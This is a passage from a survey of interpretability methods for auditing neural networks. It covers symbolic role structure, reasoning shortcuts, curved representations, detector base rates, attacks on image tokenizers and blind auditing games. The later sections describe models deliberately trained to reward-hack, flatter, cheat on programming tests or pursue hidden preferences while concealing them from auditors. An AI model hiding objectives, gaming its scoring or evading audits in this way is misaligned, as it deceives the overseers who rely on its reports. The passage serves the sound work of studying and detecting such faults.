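A list of the concepts present in an input can also omit how they are arranged. If a sentence's activation were simply the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by combining each element, or *filler*, with its position, or *role*:

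activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector of a filler and each r is the vector of its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. W and b turn the summed grids into a vector of the right size.

For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). With cats as the subject and dogs as the object, the summed grid has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the animals gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the word vectors without roles gives (1, 1) either way.

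In the DISCOVER method, researchers choose which fillers and roles to look for. A program then learns the filler and role vectors, along with W and b, so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activation. To test completeness, the researchers feed the formula's output into the rest of the network in place of the activation and check the answers.

The simplest tests used four kinds of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When roles counted each letter's position from both ends, average accuracy with the formula's output was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task and 97.3% in the other. Giving every letter the same role worked poorly, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order. Defining roles by the neighbouring letters also did worse than using positions,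 even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so success doesn't depend simply on having more vectors to adjust.

McCoy and colleagues also found this structure in seven large language models, in the activations at the full stops that end sentences and lists. But a separate decoder read those activations, so the result did not show that the language models used the structure themselves.

They tested this directly on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They replaced its activations for the variable parts of each input, across all layers, and let the model write its answer. The six tasks covered four domains:

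- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms
- computer code, where the model predicted what a short Python program returns
- language, with separate tasks for making sentences passive, changing their tense and turning them into questions.

The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object". With these, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks.

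A formula that matches a network's accuracy is weaker evidence of a good description than one that matches its answers. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right. A version driven by the formula could also get 76% right but miss different questions, and the two might then agree on as few as 52%. An auditor who wants to explain the network's errors needs a description that reproduces them.

The formula may even remove errors. The separate decoder exactly recovered 71% of sentences with varied grammar from GPT-OSS's real middle-layer activations, but 96% from the formula's versions. McCoy and colleagues think the network's structure is only approximately symbolic and the formula produces a cleaner version of it. If so, some faults will lie in the part of the activation the symbols leave out, so an auditor should keep the reconstruction error.

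The formula also lets researchers edit one part of a representation to test whether that part affects the network's output. McCoy and colleagues subtract the vector for one filler-role pair and add the vector for another. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and GPT-OSS responded as if it had read about polite economists instead of polite tourists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

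Editing the activations of the token itself was usually enough to replace a filler. Moving a filler to another role worked much less well unless the edit also included the activations of other tokens. An auditor who examines one token may therefore identify the word correctly but miss much of the information about its place in the sentence.

### Why this differs from cutting space into cells

A cell gives a whole activation one label, while the formula describes an activation as a sum of parts that can recur in other combinations. In the simplest sentences McCoy and colleagues used, any of 80 nouns could be the subject or object of any of 16 verbs, giving about 100,000 possible sentences. Telling them all apart would require a cell for each sentence, while the formula needs only 96 fillers and three roles.

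A codebook layer that sums several codes comes closer to this, but without roles it would need separate codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To check whether networks store each pair separately, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairs, in one case leaving out every list with C in third place. In nearly all the networks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, the formula still handled the missing pairs better than it could have if each pair had an unrelated vector.

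DISCOVER also works in the opposite direction from clustering. Clustering assigns a symbol to an activation, even for an input nobody has analysed, whereas DISCOVER predicts the activation from an input whose structure the researchers already know. A simple linear calculation can then recover the filler from each role, but only for the roles the researchers chose. As used here, the method can therefore confirm a suspected structure but can't reveal an unexpected one.

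A good fit also doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. Roles that count positions from both ends can reproduce roles that count only from the left, so both could fit the same network. McCoy and colleagues have good evidence that the networks combine fillers with roles on these tasks, but less evidence about which roles the networks use. The fillers are also mostly words, numbers and letters from short, controlled inputs, which are much easier to specify than the signs of a false statement or a harmful answer.

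### Right answers from wrong symbols

In some systems, designers give the symbols their meanings in advance. A neural network converts the input into symbols, and an ordinary program calculates the answer from them. Suppose such a system has to add a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5. If the network classifies both digits as 4s, the program still returns the correct answer, 8.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, distinguish two kinds of correctness. For an input x, let s(x) be the symbols the network produces, α(x) the true symbols, p the program and o(x) the right answer:

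symbol correct: s(x) = α(x)

output correct: p(s(x)) = o(x)

If the program is right, correct symbols always produce a correct answer, but wrong symbols can produce one too. Suppose the program returns 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every symbol wrong but every answer right, so training on answers alone cannot correct it.

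Bembenek and Murray trained networks on 30,000 pairs of digits, labelled only with their sums. They compared three training methods, with 100 random starts for each. In 13 of the 300 runs, the network got the sum right at least 30 percentage points more often than it read the pair correctly. In these runs, the network read a digit d sometimes as d + k and sometimes as d − k, so the two errors in a pair often cancelled out. But the sums were right only about half the time, so ordinary accuracy tests would have revealed a problem.

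The harder cases are those in which a network uses the wrong concepts but still gets every answer right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls these *reasoning shortcuts*. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. More data can solve this problem. If the data also include 4 + 4 = 8, a network that reads every 4 the same way has to read it as 4.

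In other tasks, even complete data would not help. Marconato and colleagues describe a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could then drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be misleading, because it would apply to whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

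If the network always swaps the two symbols, they could still pass all four tests in the table. Each symbol has one meaning and each meaning has one symbol. The program uses only these symbols, so they preserve its behaviour, and changing them changes the decision. Only the names are wrong, which an auditor can discover by comparing the symbols with images where pedestrians and lights have been labelled, but not by checking the car's decisions.

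*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) examines three standard tasks for right answers reached with wrong symbols. It looks at problems that a system trained on answers got right but a system using Gemini got wrong. Among these problems, the trained system had the true symbols for 0% of those about family relationships, 14% of those about pictures of simple objects, and 16% of those about identifying plants from leaves. In one family problem, its symbols included a made-up relationship, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, but its answer was still right.

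These percentages don't show how often wrong symbols occur overall. Wrong symbols are overrepresented because the selection includes problems where the program fails even with the true symbols. In the family problem, for example, Gemini had extracted the facts correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them. The figure for leaves comes from human judgements, and people agreed only moderately about the leaves' edges and shapes and hardly at all about their texture. Stein and colleagues also point out that an imperfect program can need wrong symbols to produce a right answer, so training on answers may reward them.

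### Quantities that lie on curves

Some things a network represents don't divide naturally into separate values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model keeps a count of the characters in the current line, and the activations for successive counts lie along a curve. Attention heads twist this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

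Sparse features divide the curve into stretches, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings. Labels for these stretches are useful but approximate. If ten labels evenly cover a line of 80 characters, counts of 1 and 8 share a label, but 8 and 9 get different ones. A miscount of three characters could spoil a line break without changing the label. Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt the model's counting, so such errors are a real possibility.

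More labels reduce the error, but the number needed depends on the number of dimensions. Halving the width of each cell takes twice as many cells on a curve, four times as many on a surface and eight times as many in a volume. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a curved representation that has more than one dimension and does not break down into separate one-dimensional ones. An auditor would need many more cells to track a position on such a shape than to track a count with similar precision.

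A well-known example of a curve is the circle in which language models arrange their activations for the days of the week. As *Sky sphere representation in language models* recounts, a model can work out which day comes five days after Friday by rotating this circle. This suggests that seven cells would also only approximate the representation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether models use the space between the days, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

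In an early layer, they drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an activation around it in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change in the activation affected a later layer. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

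The weekday activations form seven groups around a ring, and none of the phrases tested filled the gaps between them. Adding a time of day moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding the irrelevant phrase "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text, the activations also clustered around the seven days. Seven cells may therefore describe the days better than a continuous circle in the early layers of this model. In a late layer, moving an activation around the ring changed the output more smoothly, so the case for separate cells is weaker there.

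An auditor could use the same sensitivity test before dividing any other representation into cells. If small changes have little effect inside the proposed cells and a large effect at their boundaries, the division follows the network's behaviour. If the effect is the same everywhere, the auditor has imposed boundaries that the network's behaviour doesn't reflect.

Even well-placed cells can leave out important information. When Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that left the day uncertain, the activation moved mainly along a spoke rather than between spokes. A label that records only the day would lose this information about uncertainty, which could help an auditor find errors.

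## What an audit based on symbols can establish

An auditor with a log of the symbols for every input a system processed might report that a case looks unusual, that a certain symbol explains an error, or that the network is free of some fault. Each claim needs different evidence, and a log that supports one may offer little support for another.

### What each claim requires

To call a case unusual, an auditor needs sound cases to compare it with, a rule chosen in advance, and a false-positive rate measured on sound cases that weren't used to fit the symbols. The label means only that the case doesn't resemble past data, and the network's output may still be right. When the monitor built by Cheng and colleagues flagged 60 digits as unfamiliar, the network had read 41 of them correctly.

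Before claiming that a symbol explains a type of error, an auditor has to show that the symbol is more common in cases with that error than in similar cases without it. If the auditor tests 800 symbols from a codebook at the usual 5% significance level, about 40 will pass even if none is related to the error. The auditor therefore needs a stricter threshold (0.05 / 800, or about 0.00006) or a second set of cases to confirm the symbols that pass.

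The next step is to intervene in the running network. If the symbol causes the error, replacing it should remove the error, while an equally large change towards an unrelated symbol should not. Adding the symbol to inputs the network handles correctly should also produce the error. The code for "imitation" and "parody" that seemed to explain a misread film review went through none of these tests.

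A claim that the network is free of a fault is the hardest to support because it covers inputs nobody has tried. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen responses and finds no harmful ones. At 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of all responses could still be harmful, which is 1,000 a day for a service that produces a million responses a day. If people read only the responses that a detector flags, this upper limit also depends on the detector's recall, the share of harmful responses it flags. The limit rises to 0.11% if recall is 88%, and to 1% if recall is 10%, which is possible for an unfamiliar kind of harm.

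Random sampling also fails against a backdoor, because the trigger may never occur in ordinary use. A formal proof can cover untested inputs, but the proofs for image classifiers covered only small regions or the last few layers. A fault may also have no symbol of its own. It could lie in the reconstruction error, or in features that activate too often for anyone to interpret, if Quirke and colleagues are right that the ambiguity ends up there.

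### When the fault is rare

When faults are rare, even the modest claim that a response deserves a second look is hard to support. TRACE scores the sequence of codes and activations as a model generates a response. On Qwen's responses to WildGuard, it flagged 251 of the 284 harmful responses and 65 of the 1,441 safe ones, which gives a recall of 88%, a false-positive rate of 4.5%, a precision of 79% and an F1 of 0.837.

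Harmful responses made up 16.5% of that test set. The table shows what the same recall and false-positive rate would give at lower shares.

| Harmful share | Harmful responses flagged per 100,000 | Safe responses flagged per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% (test set) | 14,551 | 3,768 | 79% |
| 1% | 884 | 4,466 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 4,506 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 4,510 | 0.2% |

If one response in 1,000 is harmful, about 51 of every 52 alarms are false. A flagged response is still 19 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, so reviewers can use alarms to choose what to read first. But an alarm is poor grounds for accusing a user or shutting down a system.

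For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of recall. The test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector with no false alarms on its 1,441 safe responses could still have an actual false-positive rate of 0.2%, which would give a precision of about 30%. Continuous detectors have the same problem. For either kind, an auditor should check how many safe cases the test included before looking at the F1 score.

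### Do symbols detect faults better than activations?

A symbol can't contain more information than the activation it came from. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument to explain why classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers that used the original activations (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025). But the argument applies only to the best possible detector. With few labelled examples, a detector that receives less information can do better because it has fewer irrelevant details to learn from.

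TRACE compares versions of its detector that use activations alone, codes alone, or both. Adding codes to the activations barely changed F1, while using only codes lowered it by about 0.04 on WildGuard and 0.02 on S-Eval. Across three random seeds, the combined detector's F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.006 on WildGuard and 0.011 on S-Eval. The loss from using only codes is therefore well above the variation between seeds on WildGuard, but codes alone may do nearly as well on S-Eval.

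A linear probe is the baseline to beat for detecting false answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA and above 0.99 on HaluEval for linear probes trained on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. PoLLMgraph, the best of the symbol-based detectors for false answers, had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 on a test set also named TruthfulQA and 0.71 to 0.75 on one also named HaluEval.

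These figures don't settle the matter, because the tasks were different. PoLLMgraph judged answers that the models had written themselves. Aiersilan gave the models ready-made answers, half of them true and half false, and for HaluEval also supplied the passages needed to check them. A model's activations may clearly reflect an error in a supplied answer but not one in the model's own answer. Each of Aiersilan's datasets had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing, and the AUROCs are for the best layer, which favours the probe. The task also made other methods look worse than they are. Detectors that compare several freely written answers had AUROCs close to 0.5, because their scores had little to do with the supplied answer.

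Probes do less well on long reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The team's probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 properties of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The improvement was real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the team had set in advance for concluding that the probe drew on information in the activations.

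The team also continued each failed attempt many times from different points, to see when a correct answer became practically unreachable. In the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the failures in which one step ruined an attempt that could still have succeeded. No single probe located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

A symbol-based detector could be useful here if it found the step that made the attempt fail. Wei and colleagues' state-based detector predicts only whether the final answer is wrong, and they used different models and mostly different problems. Nobody appears to have compared symbols with probes on the same failed attempts.

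One result from Subhnil and colleagues favours a sparse description over raw activations. A classifier was better at separating problems that were beyond the model from attempts ruined by one step when it used transcoder features instead of the original activations. The features had continuous strengths, so this isn't evidence for discretising. The advantage may also come from the number of features, which was 40 to 64 times the number of values in the activation. Subhnil and colleagues did not check this by testing a random encoding with the same number of features.

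The better argument for symbols is that, unlike probes, they don't require the auditor to know the fault in advance. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as the topics that predict which headlines people click on. Experiments are needed to test whether the same holds for discovering faults.

### Would a second audit find the same symbols?

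If two auditors fit codebooks to the same activations from different random starting values, their symbols may not match. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle and k-means divides them into four clusters. Each cluster covers a quarter of the circle, but the quarters can start anywhere. If the second auditor's boundaries are 45 degrees away from the first's, every cluster in one audit splits evenly between two clusters in the other, even though both codebooks have the same reconstruction error.

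Stable scores are weak evidence of stable symbols, yet most published checks test only whether scores are stable. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* describes both its codebooks and k-means as sensitive to their starting values. Across three seeds, removing a code's direction changed RoBERTa's confidence on news articles by 0.726 ± 0.003, but this doesn't show whether the same words shared a code each time. The three runs of TRACE's detector all used one codebook, so, as Garg and colleagues note, the runs don't measure how much the codes would vary.

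Scores can vary enough between runs to change a ranking. Garg and colleagues removed a code's direction from Llama's activations on film reviews and measured the effect on a probe's accuracy. The effects for CLVQ-VAE and the single-layer codebook differed by less than 2 points, while CLVQ-VAE's runs had a spread of about 6 points.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features in an autoencoder with 131,000 features reappeared when training started from a different seed. More features reappear in smaller autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of the features in an autoencoder with 512, 87.0% in one with 4,096 and 54.5% in one with 32,768.

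The features that don't recur may matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to rare details of wording, and each has little effect. Groups of them cover the same few dimensions in every run, but each run divides those dimensions differently, much as k-means does with the circle. If codebooks behave the same way, an auditor should trust a finding about a region of activations more than one about a single code.

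The number of symbols is another arbitrary choice. TRACE's F1 on WildGuard was 0.820 with 400 codes, 0.837 with 800 and 0.836 with 1,200, so the number made little difference to its performance. But Gemini named the codes only in the 800-code version, and those names can't simply carry over to the others. The choice matters most for finite-state machines, where, as Kolen objected, a different division into symbols can change how complex the system appears.

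The choice of layer also affects what an auditor can find. Aiersilan's linear probes worked best between layers 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral on ordinary text, but at layers 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen. Garg and colleagues chose TRACE's layers by testing which one best separated harmful from safe responses, which requires labels for the fault. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such labels and would have to fit symbols at several layers, which multiplies the number of false leads.

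### Small changes at a cell border

The three cluster centres in the opening example were A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.6, 0.6). The activation (0.8, 0.31) is closest to C and (0.8, 0.29) is closest to A, so a change of 0.02 gives a different symbol. An auditor can measure this risk as the distance from an activation z to the border between its own centre c and another centre c′:

margin = (‖z − c′‖² − ‖z − c‖²) / (2 ‖c − c′‖)

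The margin is about 0.14 for (0.7, 0.4) but only 0.008 for (0.8, 0.31). Storing the smallest margin next to each symbol would show which log entries a slight disturbance could have changed.

The best evidence on such changes comes from image tokenizers, which convert pictures into codes for other models to use. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers built on these tokenizers. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range cut average accuracy with one tokenizer, UniTok, from 84.1% to zero. Retraining UniTok's encoder to give normal and manipulated images similar activations raised accuracy under this attack to as much as 65.1%, but lowered accuracy on normal images to 77.8%.

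When errors accompany changed codes, the changed codes are not necessarily the cause. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two attacks on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. One attack pushed activations just across cell borders, while the other kept pushing. Both changed nearly all the codes, but the first left 98% of the answers intact and the second left only 1%. Under the second attack, the model reported eye disease in a healthy retina. Random noise changed 75% of the codes and did no harm.

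This is probably because neighbouring codes have similar vectors, so crossing a border only slightly changes what the model receives. But a log of only code numbers would look almost completely different in all three cases. An auditor who treated each changed code as a warning would raise false alarms over harmless noise. Comparing the codes' vectors would help, because the damaging attack moved the activations about twice as far as the harmless one.

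Whether the codes reveal an attack also depends on the attack's target, so a successful test against one attack gives little assurance against another. Lee and Vijayan found that the symbols mostly still indicated the right class when the classifier's answer changed. Similarly, when Loughzali and colleagues attacked a classifier that received images rebuilt from the codes, its AUROC fell almost to zero, while a probe on the codes' vectors still had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78. When they attacked the tokenizer instead, the classifier still worked, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.239 for the most fragile tokenizer.

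In networks that compute through codes, the codebook itself can introduce errors. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of LLaVA-1.6 that passes image information to the language model with either a codebook version or a continuous version, both trained the same way. Only the codebook version produced a pattern of early attention that they link to describing objects that aren't in the picture. None of these studies covers codebooks fitted afterwards to a language model's activations, where changing a symbol alters the log but not the answer.

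### When the data change

Symbols can also become outdated. A stored reconstruction error can reveal some activations of a kind that didn't exist when the codebook was fitted, but a code can also stop being a useful warning even though what triggers it hasn't changed.

Suppose a code appears in 10% of harmful responses and 1% of safe ones. If a third of all responses are harmful, as in TRACE's training data for Qwen on WildGuard, then 83% of the responses containing the code are harmful. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, that share falls to 1%. The code's stored harm score doesn't adjust for this difference, so an auditor has to recalculate it for the system's actual traffic.

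Garg and colleagues tested TRACE with responses written by other models. Training on another model's responses lowered TRACE's F1 on S-Eval by at most 0.054. They fitted a new codebook and detector each time, so the result shows that labelled responses can be reused but leaves untested whether an old codebook still works on new data. PoLLMgraph's weaker results on unfamiliar topics are a reason to expect an old codebook to perform somewhat worse. Measuring that loss would require freezing the codebook, the harm scores and the cutoff, then testing all three on later data.

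### Planted faults and blind auditors

An auditor who already knows the fault can nearly always find a symbol that seems to match it. A fairer test is to plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this kind of *auditing game* for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored, a behaviour called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four blind teams discovered the objective. Sparse autoencoder features helped, but these features have continuous strengths, and the teams could combine them with other evidence.

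People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

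With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. The sparse autoencoder tool listed the 50 strongest features at each token for 50 general prompts, after a language model had filtered out incoherent lists, so its output was close to a log of symbols. It clearly helped only with models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Features about regulation and governance led the agent to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1. With three other tools, however, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

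The agent sometimes missed a fault even when the list contained the right feature. In models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and did not find the cheating. A behaviour that appears only in certain conversations may not be detectable in activations from general prompts. No tool that used activations helped find the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

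Better ways of reading activations may change these results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and reports better results than earlier interpretability methods at uncovering information that a model hides. In AuditBench, this method was one of the two strongest tools that used activations, although simpler tools that only prompted the model did better. Its answers are ordinary sentences, so it doesn't need a fixed set of symbols.

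Success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps in these games also helps with natural behaviours. AuditBench's results also varied greatly with the training method, from an average success rate of 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

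These rates also make a clean result weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a certain fault, and a method detects that fault 58% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault falls only to 30%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to 44%. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

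No method based on on/off patterns, clusters, codebooks or finite-state machines appears to have passed a blind audit of this kind. None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench used one. The closest results come from activation clustering, which found poisoned images that researchers had planted, but they knew what kind of fault to look for. Gemini named TRACE's codes without access to their harm scores, but its task was to describe the codes, not to find a hidden fault.

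AuditBench's models and agent are public, so someone could run the missing test. It would need sound models as well as faulty ones, and the auditors would have to finalize their codebook before learning which models were faulty. One group could use the symbols and another could use probes and ordinary prompting, and both would count false accusations as well as discoveries. Repeating the test with codebooks from several random seeds would show whether a discovery depended on one particular division of the activations.
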